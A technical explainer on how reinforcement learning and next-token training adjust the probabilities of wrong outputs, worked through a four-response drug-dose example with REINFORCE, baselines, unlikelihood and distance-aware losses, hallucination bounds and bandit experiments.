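# Why reinforcement learning and language model training rarely penalise wrong outputs by degree

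## Rewards, penalties and gradients

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers train it in two stages. First, it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Then, in reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Neither stage routinely penalises worse errors more heavily, as a teacher marking a physics paper might by taking off one mark for a rounding error and ten for an answer that is out by a factor of a thousand. A wrong output often brings no correction, and when it does, the size of the correction may be unrelated to how wrong the output was.

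People often describe this by saying that training "only rewards". That phrase combines several claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others. Distinguishing them requires some terms and one equation.

### Tokens, logits and probabilities

*Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it by giving each candidate a probability. Strictly speaking, the candidates are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most common English words are single tokens, while the German *Energieinhalt* takes three. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

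The network arrives at its probabilities in two steps. It first computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. This score is the logit, and it can be any real number. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin work this through for the words "So long and thanks for", with the vocabulary cut down to four candidates. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to such probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until a token comes up that marks the end. The complete output for one prompt is a response.

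From here on, we use one invented example, in which a clinician asks a model for the dose of a drug. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the model has only four possible responses, each a single token.

| Response | What it is | Probability | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mg | the right dose | 0.4 | 1.39 |
| 55 mg | a near miss | 0.3 | 1.10 |
| 500 mg | a dangerous overdose | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| "I don't know" | an abstention | 0.1 | 0 |

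Only the differences between logits matter, so the zero in the last row is a convention. If the clinician asked the question ten times, the model would recommend the overdose twice on average.

Softmax makes the probabilities of the four responses sum to 1, so raising one logit lowers the probabilities of the other responses. If the logit of 50 mg rises by 0.5 and the other three logits stay the same, the probabilities become 0.52, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08. The other three responses, including the near miss and the overdose, each lose the same fraction of their probability, about a fifth. A wrong answer can therefore become less likely without being penalised directly.

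### The two stages of training

The first stage of training aims to lower the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If a training document continues with "50 mg", the loss in the example is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. If the model had given that token a probability of 0.9, the loss would have been 0.11. For each parameter, the gradient shows how fast the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. A gradient step then moves all the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets how far. The steps are small. For OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, the learning rate peaked at 0.0003 in the initial training and 0.00001 in later fine-tuning, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later phases of training.

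Likelihood training here means any training that raises the probability of the next token in a given text. It includes pretraining on web documents and supervised fine-tuning, in which the texts are example prompts with good responses. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss but leaves the prompt's tokens out of it, so that the model learns to produce responses and not questions. In both cases the text comes from outside the model. Jurafsky and Martin point out that, whatever the model predicts at each position, the training procedure supplies the correct token as context for the next prediction, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes.

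In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes the response, and the training signal depends on what it wrote. The vocabulary comes from an older field, in which an agent acts in an environment and collects rewards. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, treated as a probability distribution over responses; in the example, it is the column of four probabilities. The reward is a number that a grader gives to a response, and it can be positive, zero or negative. Lambert describes how the language model version differs from the classic one. In a textbook task such as balancing a pole on a cart, each push changes the situation and earns its own reward. In the usual set-up for language models, the whole response counts as one action with one reward, and the next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of what the model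 wrote.

Rewards have two main sources. Developers can train a second model on human comparisons between pairs of responses and use its score as the reward. For mathematics and code they more often use a verifier, which is a program or model that marks a response right or wrong. A verifier for the dose question would check whether the response matches the reference answer, 50 mg.

Dividing training into two stages is a simplification. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with reinforcement learning, then went back to supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, most of them the model's own filtered outputs, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. Several of the 2026 models that Lambert surveys finish training by learning from the token probabilities of multiple specialist models. Each step works the same way regardless of the order.

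### The REINFORCE update

Reinforcement learning tries to raise the expected reward, which is the average score over all the responses the model might produce, each weighted by its probability. For a prompt x it is

J = Σ π(y | x) · r(y)

where the sum runs over all responses y, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to y, and r(y) is the reward. If 50 mg earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the example has J = 0.4.

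With four responses one could work out the gradient of J directly. A real model has far too many possible responses for that, so the algorithm has to estimate the gradient from the few it samples. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed how, and named the resulting family of methods REINFORCE. The derivation is short. Write ∇ for the gradient with respect to the parameters. The rewards are fixed numbers, so ∇J = Σ r(y) · ∇π(y | x). The rules of calculus give ∇ log π = ∇π / π, and therefore ∇π = π · ∇ log π. Substituting,

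∇J = Σ π(y | x) · r(y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

The right-hand side is now an average under the policy's own probabilities, so sampling from the policy can estimate it. The logarithm brings in a division by π, which corrects for how often the model produces each response. The model produces 50 mg twice as often as 500 mg, and without the division, 50 mg would receive extra weight just for being more frequent.

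Williams's rule has one more ingredient, a baseline b, which the algorithm subtracts from the reward. For one sampled response the update is

Δθ = α · (r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

where θ stands for the parameters and α for the learning rate. The difference r − b is the advantage (some methods rescale it as well). The last factor points in the direction that makes the sampled response more likely. The advantage decides whether the step goes that way or the opposite way, and how far. Lambert reads the rule in just these terms: a positive weight makes the response more likely and a negative weight makes it less likely. A step of the latter kind is a negative update. When the advantage is zero, the response has no effect.

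Williams proved that subtracting the baseline does not change the average update, provided that b does not depend on the output the model sampled. Subtracting it does reduce noise, which is severe when an algorithm has only a handful of responses to learn from and each scores 0 or 1. One common baseline is a running average of past rewards. Another is the average reward of other responses to the same prompt, and GRPO, a popular method for training reasoning models, starts from the same idea. Some algorithms train a separate network to predict the reward. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) explains that, with a baseline near the average, the update raises the probability of outputs that score above average and lowers the probability of those that score below it.

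The rule also applies to responses longer than one token, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and the advantage multiplies the whole sum. *ARCA* (2026) describes how, in methods without a separate network to predict rewards, every token in the response receives the same advantage. If a solution has forty correct lines and an error in the forty-first, a negative advantage lowers the probability of the correct lines along with that of the error.

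The algorithms that developers use add safeguards to this core. Many limit how far one batch of responses can move the policy, and some subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. This penalty depends on how much the model's probabilities have changed, not on whether the answer is wrong, so right answers can incur it too.

### Three questions behind "training only rewards"

With the update rule in hand, the claim that training "only rewards" separates into three questions:

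1. Is the number given to a wrong output negative?
2. Does a wrong output change the model at all?
3. Does the change grow with the size of the error?

The reward values themselves are largely a matter of convention. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, a study of how to weight right and wrong responses, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) assume a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, use +1 and −1. A reward of 0 can still penalise a wrong answer, because the sign of the update depends on the advantage, r − b, and not on r alone. If 500 mg earns 0 and the baseline is 0.4, the average reward in the example, the advantage is −0.4 and the step makes the overdose less likely. Conversely, a reward of −1 against a baseline of −1 gives an advantage of 0 and leaves the model unchanged.

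Williams compares two learning rules that differ in whether a failure changes the learner at all, which is an old design choice. Both apply to a simple unit that outputs 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Under the "reward-inaction" rule, the unit's weights change in proportion to r · (y − p), where r is the reward and y is the output, so a reward of 0 leaves the weights unchanged. The "reward-penalty" rule adds a second term, λ · (1 − r) · (1 − y − p), where λ is a positive number no greater than 1. With this term, a reward of 0 shifts the unit towards the output it did not choose. This is a sensible correction for a unit with two outputs, since if one is wrong the other is presumably better. But a language model that has just produced 500 mg has more than one alternative, so penalising that answer does not identify the right one.

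Any rule of this kind also requires the model to produce the error during training. An overdose with a probability of 0.2 will appear in most batches of ten responses, but one with a probability of one in a million will almost never appear. An output that the model never samples receives no reward, positive or negative, however dangerous it would be.

Of the quantities that make up the update, only the reward can carry information about the size of the error. The learning rate is the same for every response. The gradient of the log-probability depends on the model's current parameters and the tokens it sampled, and contains no information about pharmacology. A baseline of the kind covered by Williams's proof does not depend on which response was sampled. If the verifier checks for 50 mg and returns 0 for anything else, then 55 mg, 500 mg and "I don't know" all have an advantage of −0.4, which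 does not distinguish a rounding error from an overdose or an honest abstention. If a grader instead returned −0.1 for 55 mg and −10 for 500 mg, the learning signal would contain a graded penalty, meaning a negative signal whose size depends on how bad the error is.

The answers to all three questions differ between methods. For the second, Decugis and colleagues list more than two dozen ways to compute the weights on right and wrong responses. In some, failures get no downward push. In many, the downward push on failures exactly equals the upward push on successes, and in a few it can be larger.

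Likelihood training fits the same scheme less neatly, because it has no grader and no rewards. Zhu and colleagues note that reinforcing correct responses resembles supervised fine-tuning. In the update rule, replacing the advantage with a constant 1 and the sampled response with a text from the training data leaves a step that raises the likelihood of that text. No wrong output appears in the formula, but the model may still have given "500 mg" a probability of 0.2 where the document continues with "50 mg". The three questions then concern what the step does to that 0.2.

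## What next-token training does to wrong tokens

When a training document continues with "50 mg", which the model assigned a probability of 0.4, the loss is −ln 0.4. The 0.2 assigned to the overdose does not appear in the loss, but it still affects the gradient, because softmax computes each of the four probabilities from all four logits.

### The gradient on the logits

In terms of the logits, the next-token loss (textbooks call it cross-entropy) is

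L = −log p(target) = −z(target) + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

To find how the loss responds to one logit zᵢ, differentiate the two terms separately. The first gives −1 if token i is the target and 0 otherwise. The second gives exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is pᵢ, the token's probability. Together,

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. Training moves against the gradient, so each logit changes in proportion to yᵢ − pᵢ. The table shows a single step of size 1, far larger than any real step.

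| Response | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mg (target) | 0.40 | +0.6 | 0.60 |
| 55 mg | 0.30 | −0.3 | 0.18 |
| 500 mg | 0.20 | −0.2 | 0.14 |
| "I don't know" | 0.10 | −0.1 | 0.08 |

Next-token training lowers the probability of every wrong token, and lowers it most for the one the model considered most probable. In this example, that token is the near miss, which loses 39% of its probability. The overdose loses 32%, and "I don't know" loses 25%, even though it is not a false statement.

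The size of the push depends on the model's confidence in the wrong token, not on how harmful that token is. If the model gave the 500 mg overdose a probability of 0.9, training would lower that token's logit by 0.9. If 55 mg and 500 mg swapped probabilities, the loss would stay at 0.92.

The target is also whatever the document contains, including its errors. If a typing error turns 50 mg into 500 mg, the training step raises the logit of the overdose by 0.8 and lowers that of the correct dose by 0.4. Over many documents, these changes cancel out once the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If 95 documents in 100 give 50 mg and the other five give 500 mg, the loss is lowest when the model recommends the overdose 5% of the time. None of these documents answers "I don't know", so the probability of that answer goes to zero whether or not the model has learned the dose.

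The table treats the four logits as independent. In a real network they all depend on the same parameters, so a change that raises "50 mg" can also raise similar answers. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) measured the effect on whole answers. Fine-tuning on correct answers made those answers more likely and irrelevant ones less likely, but the likelihood of plausible wrong answers hardly fell. Going by the gradient formula alone, plausible wrong answers should fall more than irrelevant ones, because they start with more probability and so get a larger downward push.

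### Exposure bias

In likelihood training the model always continues a given text, but in use it has to continue text it has written itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. If the model has just written "500 mg", it must continue a sentence that few training documents contain. It may add a schedule for taking 500 mg twice a day, and likelihood training has never corrected it in that position.

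In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues argued that small errors accumulate as a model writes. They trained a 16-layer model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages by always choosing the most probable word. In its continuations, 44% of four-word sequences repeated earlier ones, compared with 0.6% in human text. One continuation about the languages in a song ended up repeating the word "Portuguese" over and over.

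Exposure bias cannot fully explain the repetition, because the same model's predictions were skewed towards repetition even when it was continuing human text. Its top prediction had already appeared in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the actual next word. Part of that gap is harmless, since the most probable word is often a common one such as "the".

Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on a model's own correct responses both remove the mismatch between the text a model trains on and the text it writes, because both train the model on its own outputs. Likelihood training on outside text does not remove the mismatch, no matter how long training runs.

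### Falsehoods without labels

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that pretraining data also carry no "true/false" labels, so the model sees only positive examples of fluent language. The web contains sentences such as "500 mg would be fatal", but the model is trained to predict them like any other text, and nothing connects them to the probability of "500 mg" in another document.

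In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proved that next-token training leads to false statements even if every training document is true. They compared writing valid text with judging whether a given text is valid.

The set-up is as follows. There is a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid ones, V, and errors, E. The training distribution p gives no probability to errors. The model p̂ gives them some total probability, err, which is its rate of false output. The judging task draws half its items from the training distribution and half uniformly from the errors. To use the language model as a judge, call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Let err_iiv be the share of items that this "is-it-valid" classifier gets wrong. Then

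err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total the training distribution gives them.

The proof splits the classifier's mistakes into false texts above the threshold and valid texts below it. The judging task draws each of these false texts with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model writes it with probability above 1/|E|, so each adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. Doubling the misclassified valid texts' share of the judging task gives the training distribution's total probability below the threshold, and the model's total there is within δ of that. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's total, because there are |V| of them and none has more than 1/|E|, so errors must account for the rest.

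A question about someone's birthday illustrates the bound. Suppose the training distribution always gives the right date, and a model that has not learned it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 errors and two valid responses, the right date and an abstention. No response has a probability above the classifier's threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels everything an error and misclassifies the valid half of the items. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

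A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. The bound allows this because the model's δ is 1, since it puts all its probability on a response that the training distribution never gives. Next-token training works against such a large δ. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probabilities of all the texts above the threshold by a common factor, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one. When the factor is 1, the slope of the loss with respect to it has magnitude δ. Whenever δ is not zero, some adjustment of this kind therefore lowers the loss, and a well-trained model flexible enough to make the adjustment ends up with a small δ. Later stages of training can raise δ again, and Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has stopped making things up to be poorly calibrated, as measured by δ.

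When is the judging task hard? One case is facts without a pattern. Kalai and colleagues model them as prompts whose single right answer is random and unrelated to the answers to other prompts. Among N training examples, let s be the number of prompts that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%, any training algorithm then produces a model with

err ≥ s − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

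where min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt. The result rests on an estimator due to Alan Turing: the share of observations that have occurred exactly once approximates the chance that the next one will be new. Facts seen once thus indicate how many facts the model has never seen. If 20% of birthday examples are one-offs and N is 100 million, the bound comes to about 18%, leaving out δ. With 10,000 examples the correction term exceeds 0.9 and the bound is empty. For country capitals, which appear many times in any large collection, s is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

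Some errors come from the limits of the model rather than from missing facts. A model that predicts each word from only the previous two cannot tell whether "was completely out of" should end in "her mind" or "his mind" when the only clue is a "she" or "he" at the start of the sentence. Kalai and colleagues show that such a model must be wrong at least half the time on an even mix of the two, however much text it trains on.

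The bound does not prove that missing penalties cause false statements. The is-it-valid classifier comes from a task with labelled errors, yet it still fails on random facts. OpenAI compares this to predicting a pet's birthday from its photograph, where even perfect labels would not help. Labelled errors cannot supply a fact that the data lack, but they might teach a model to abstain, which is the aim of the scoring changes that Kalai and colleagues propose.

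### What correct examples can teach

In 1967, E. Mark Gold asked what a learner can work out from correct examples when there is a pattern to find. The learner knows a list of candidate languages, each a set of valid strings, and reads an endless stream of examples for one of them. It succeeds if it eventually names the right language and never changes its answer again. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) restates the main results. A learner can succeed on any countable list if the stream contains every string, correctly labelled as valid or invalid, but it fails on some quite simple lists if the stream contains only valid strings.

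Suppose a learner sees only safe doses and must choose among the candidates "every dose up to 1 mg is safe", "every dose up to 2 mg is safe" and so on, plus "every dose is safe". If it concludes at some point that there is no limit, but the limit is in fact the highest dose it has seen, no later example will contradict it. If it instead always names the highest dose so far as the limit, it will be wrong forever if no limit exists. A single dose marked "unsafe" would rule out the no-limit candidate. In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that a learner can always settle on the right candidate from correct examples alone exactly when each candidate contains some finite set of examples that no smaller candidate within it also contains. "Every dose is safe" fails this condition, because any finite set of doses also fits under some limit.

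Generating valid strings is easier than identifying the language they come from. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for any countable list of infinite languages, valid examples are enough for a learner to eventually produce only new valid strings. The learner can do this by keeping to a small part of the language, and covering more of it is harder. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi (2026) showed that some collections of languages cannot be generated if errors must eventually stop, but can be if errors may continue forever at a rate that falls to zero.

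*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) models a detector that receives true statements and can check whether a language model would produce any given statement. The detector must eventually decide correctly whether the language model ever produces a false one. Karbasi and colleagues proved that this is possible from true statements alone exactly when a learner could identify the language from them. One direction of the proof is easy, because a detector that can identify the language can then look for outputs outside it. For the other direction, they run the detector on each candidate language as if it were a language model's output. True examples eliminate the candidates that leave out something true, and the detector eliminates those that include something false.

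With labelled errors, detection is always possible. The detector only has to check whether the language model produces any statement marked false.

These theorems describe what a learner can achieve with unlimited computation, clean data and endless time. That makes the impossibility results strong, though they concern worst-case collections, and drug doses may be more regular. The positive result needs more caution because it assumes that every false statement eventually appears with a label, which no dataset comes close to providing, and that each label is attached to the right statement. Li and colleagues studied a learner that sees pairs of strings, exactly one of them valid, without being told which. With clean data, it can identify fewer collections from these pairs than from valid strings alone, but if some of the data are corrupted, pairs can work better for certain collections.

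### Penalties on chosen tokens

Welleck and colleagues changed the next-token loss so that it pushes down specific tokens. Their method, unlikelihood training, takes a set of negative candidates c at each position and adds a second term to the loss:

L = −log p(target) − α · Σ log(1 − p(c))

The new term is small when a candidate is improbable and grows without limit as its probability approaches 1. The weight α sets its strength. For a single candidate, differentiating as before shows that the term lowers the candidate's logit by an extra α · p(c) and raises the other tokens' logits by the same total, split in proportion to their probabilities. In the dose example, with 500 mg as the candidate and α = 1, the downward push on the overdose doubles to 0.4. The correct dose gets an extra upward push of 0.1, and the term offsets a little of the ordinary loss's downward push on the near miss and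 the abstention.

Welleck and colleagues wanted to reduce repetition, so the candidates in their experiments were words that had already occurred in the passage, not false statements. This token-level penalty cut repeated four-word sequences from 44% to 28%. They then fine-tuned for 1,500 updates, about half of which penalised repeats in continuations the model had written, which deals with exposure bias directly. Repeats fell to 6%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts human text, rose slightly from 25.6 to 26.7. Crowdworkers preferred the fine-tuned model's text to the original model's in 82% of comparisons.

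This redistribution can also raise the probability of other wrong tokens. With α = 1, this happens once a candidate's probability exceeds 0.5, because the penalty then raises the other wrong tokens more than the ordinary loss lowers them. Welleck and colleagues noted this in their gradient analysis. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, treated it as a defect, since a penalty on one bad token should not promote irrelevant ones. They also found that when there are several candidates, the penalty may fail to lower a given candidate at all, because each one receives part of the probability taken from the others.

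Their alternative compares the candidates with the target directly:

L = log(1 + Σ exp(z(c) − z(target)))

This loss depends only on the logits of the target and the candidates, so its gradient on every other token is zero. Jiang and colleagues add it to the ordinary loss. The table gives the resulting logit changes for a step of size 1, with 500 mg as the only candidate.

| Response | Ordinary loss | With unlikelihood term | With contrastive term |
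|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mg | +0.600 | +0.700 | +0.933 |
| 55 mg | −0.300 | −0.225 | −0.300 |
| 500 mg | −0.200 | −0.400 | −0.533 |
| "I don't know" | −0.100 | −0.075 | −0.100 |

With either added term, training pushes the overdose down more than any other token. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the small version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, repeated four-word sequences fell from 51% with the ordinary loss to 14% with the full unlikelihood method and 0.8% with the contrastive one. Human text had 1.1%. They describe the increase in perplexity as minor. It was minor on passages of 512 tokens, where perplexity rose from 18.0 to 18.7, but on passages of 50 tokens it rose from 26 to 64.

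Somebody still has to choose the candidates. Repeated words are easy to find automatically, but listing dangerous doses takes a pharmacist or a reference work. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* gives some reason to think this effort could be worthwhile. Its model, Likra, has one part fine-tuned on correct answers and another on incorrect ones, and it scores an answer by the difference between their log-likelihoods. The part trained only on incorrect answers learned to tell them from correct ones. It mainly lowered the scores of plausible errors, which training on correct answers had barely changed. The model learned more from plausible wrong answers than from correct ones, because the original model already gave the correct ones a fairly high likelihood. However, Likra never directly penalises wrong answers in the part trained on correct ones, so the experiment doesn't show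 what effect that would have.

### Losses that reflect numerical distance

For numbers, the size of an error is easy to compute, and several recent methods build it into the loss. One is the number token loss of Zausinger and colleagues. As *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) implements it, the model's probabilities are first restricted to tokens that are numbers, and the loss is the expected distance from the right value:

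L_num = Σ pᵢ · |vᵢ − v(target)|

where vᵢ is the value of token i. Training adds this to the ordinary loss with a weight λ.

In the dose example, the three numbers have restricted probabilities of 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22. The near miss contributes 0.33 × 5, or 1.7, to the loss, and the overdose contributes 0.22 × 450, or 100. The gradient on each logit is pᵢ times that token's distance minus the average distance of 102. The near miss's distance is well below that average, so this term on its own raises its logit. With λ = 0.005, the combined step applies a graded penalty within ordinary next-token training, lowering the overdose's logit by 0.59 and the near miss's by only 0.14.

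*Teaching Metric Distance to Discrete Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) introduced a different method, DIST2Loss, which changes the target. The ordinary loss has a target of 1 for the right token and 0 for all others. DIST2Loss adds a second target that gives each token a weight proportional to exp(−d/τ), where d is its distance from the right answer and τ controls how quickly the weight falls off. If the right digit is 5, d is the squared difference and τ is 1, then 5 receives 0.56, 4 and 6 receive 0.21 each, and 3 and 7 receive 0.01 each. The gradient is again probability minus target, so if the model gives 4 a probability of 0.05, this part of the loss raises it towards 0.21, even though 4 is wrong. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) uses the same loss with the plain difference as its distance, and applies it only to number tokens.

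Evidence about the benefits of these losses comes mostly from accuracy scores. *DEL* (2026), which proposes another loss for digits, chose the expected-distance form of the number token loss because it had generally given better accuracy than the alternative. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* tuned λ by exact-match accuracy on school mathematics problems and on reading clock faces. Exact-match accuracy counts 55 mg and 500 mg as equally wrong, so a higher score does not show whether large errors became rarer.

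The way a model splits numbers into tokens limits these losses further. Many models write numbers digit by digit, so the distance applies to each digit separately. If the right answer is 500, writing 900 and writing 504 each put one digit off by four, and the distance is the same even though the first error is a hundred times larger. These losses can also miss the tenfold overdose entirely. "50 mg" and "500 mg" share their first two digits, and then the document has "mg" where the model would write another zero. The number token loss is zero wherever the correct token is not a number, so only the ordinary loss applies to that extra zero.

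## When the sign of a reward matters

Suppose one verifier gives 1 for the right dose and 0 for anything else, while another gives 0 for the right dose and −1 for anything else. Both lead to the same REINFORCE update on average because their rewards differ by a constant, even though the first seems only to reward and the second only to punish.

### Why a constant cancels out

The proof is short. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial on policy optimization, starts from the fact that the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one:

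Σ π(y | x) = 1

The right-hand side never changes, so the gradient of the left-hand side is zero. Substituting ∇π = π · ∇ log π, the same step as in the derivation of REINFORCE, gives

Σ π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y | x) = 0

Subtracting a baseline b from every reward subtracts b times the average of ∇ log π over the sampled responses from the expected update. This average is zero when the responses are sampled from the current policy, so the baseline doesn't change the expected update. In off-policy training, the responses come from a different policy and the average may not be zero, so a baseline can change the expected update.

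If every sampled response in the dose example had an advantage of 1, the updates to the overdose's logit would cancel on average. The model would sample 500 mg one time in five, and a step of size 1 would then raise that logit by 0.8. The other four times, the step would lower it by 0.2.

Now suppose the right dose, 50 mg, gets a reward of 1 and every other answer gets 0. Without a baseline, sampling 50 mg changes the four logits by +0.6, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, and sampling anything else changes nothing. Since the model samples 50 mg with probability 0.4, the expected changes are +0.24, −0.12, −0.08 and −0.04. The next table uses a baseline of 0.4, so right answers have an advantage of 0.6 and wrong ones −0.4.

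| Sampled response | Chance | Logit of 50 mg | Logit of 55 mg | Logit of 500 mg | Logit of "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mg | 0.4 | +0.36 | −0.18 | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| 55 mg | 0.3 | +0.16 | −0.28 | +0.08 | +0.04 |
| 500 mg | 0.2 | +0.16 | +0.12 | −0.32 | +0.04 |
| "I don't know" | 0.1 | +0.16 | +0.12 | +0.08 | −0.36 |
| Expected change | | +0.24 | −0.12 | −0.08 | −0.04 |

The last row matches the result without a baseline, although only the second scheme changes the model after a wrong answer. With a baseline of 1, the rewards would become 0 and −1, so the model would learn only from its wrong answers, but the expected change would still be the same.

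The baseline changes only the noise. Without it, the logit of 50 mg moves by either 0.6 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.29. With it, the logit moves by either 0.36 or 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Williams wrote in 1992 that his analysis gave no basis for choosing between baselines, though most researchers believed that comparing rewards with a running average worked better.

The expected update also describes only one step. Training takes many steps, and each one changes the policy that produces the next samples.

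### How positive rewards reinforce early mistakes

If the right dose earns a reward of 2 and everything else earns 1, with no baseline, the expected change is still the one in the table. But if the model happens to sample the 500 mg overdose first, that response has an advantage of +1, and a step of size 1 raises its probability from 0.2 to 0.43 while the right dose falls from 0.4 to 0.26. The overdose is now the most likely response, and sampling it again would raise its probability further. With many samples per step, the larger rewards for right answers would outweigh this effect, but with few samples, all-positive rewards reinforce whatever the model sampled.

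Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied this effect in bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives that arm's reward. In their two-armed test, the better arm gave a reward of 1 and the worse arm gave 0. They set the baseline to −1, so the arms had advantages of 2 and 1, as in the dose example above. They ran 100 trials of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The learner settled on the worse arm in 5% of trials at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

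Their learner used the natural policy gradient, a variant of REINFORCE that rescales each step according to how strongly the parameters affect the probabilities. Plain REINFORCE changes the sampled arm's logit by the advantage times (1 − p), where p is the arm's probability, so its steps shrink as p approaches 1. The natural policy gradient instead divides the advantage by p, which keeps the steps from shrinking.

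A learner can get trapped on the worse arm. Starting from even odds with a step size of 1, it picks the worse arm first with probability 0.5. That pull raises the arm's probability to 0.88, a second raises it to 0.96 and a third to 0.98. Multiplying the whole series gives a 41% chance that the learner never picks the better arm.

Any baseline between 0 and 1 removes the trap, because the worse arm then has a negative advantage and pulling either arm moves the learner towards the better one. A baseline of 0 also works here, because pulling the worse arm changes nothing. So a verifier that gives 1 or 0 avoids this problem even without a baseline, but a grader that gives partial credit can bring it back.

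Chung and colleagues' three-armed bandit has such an intermediate option. The arms gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the learner began with less than a 1% chance of picking the best arm. To separate the effects of sign and noise, they first calculated the baseline that makes the updates least noisy. The variance of the updates is quadratic in the baseline, so moving the baseline 0.5 above or 0.5 below that value increases the noise equally.

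Nevertheless, some of the 15 plotted runs with the lower baseline ended on the second-best arm, which had a reward of 0.7, while every run with the higher baseline reached the best arm. Even with the least noisy baseline, some runs ended on the wrong arm, because that baseline can fall below 0.7, and then pulling the second-best arm makes the policy more likely to pull it again. When the baseline was the average reward under the current policy, every run reached the best arm, though sometimes slowly. Chung and colleagues also proved that a baseline between the best and second-best rewards guarantees success in this bandit, but choosing one requires knowing those rewards in advance.

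A similar pattern appeared in a grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, the best in the farthest room. With the lowest baseline, the natural policy gradient got stuck on behaviour that reached no goal within the time limit. With higher baselines, the learner kept its choices varied for longer and earned more reward, though it did not fully converge to the best route. Results with the plain policy gradient were less consistent. In one version of the four-room test, a higher baseline kept behaviour more varied but lowered performance.

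### How fast a learner commits to one option

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, introduced a measure of this tendency, the committal rate. Suppose that a learner happens to pick the same action a at every step, and let πₜ(a) be the action's probability after t steps. The committal rate is

κ(a) = sup { α ≥ 0 : tᵅ · [1 − πₜ(a)] stays bounded as t grows }

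If the chance of picking anything else shrinks like 1/t, the rate is 1. If it shrinks exponentially, the rate is infinite.

A learner's committal rate for an action measures how quickly the chance of picking anything else shrinks as the learner keeps picking that action. If this rate exceeds 1 for any worse action, the learner provably cannot be certain to find the best one. The chance of picking the same action forever is the product of its probabilities at each step, which stays above zero only if the chances of picking something else add up to a finite total. At a rate of 1, those chances shrink in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so the learner eventually tries another action. At a rate of 2, they shrink in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9, and so on, which has a finite sum, so the learner may never try another.

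With positive rewards and no baseline, the natural policy gradient has an infinite committal rate, while the plain policy gradient has a rate of 1. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) showed that using the average reward as a baseline lowers the natural policy gradient's rate to 1. Once a learner picks one action almost every time, its average reward is close to that action's reward, so the advantage is almost zero. The variance of the updates remains unbounded, so noise reduction cannot explain the improvement. GRPO's baseline is also an estimate of the average reward.

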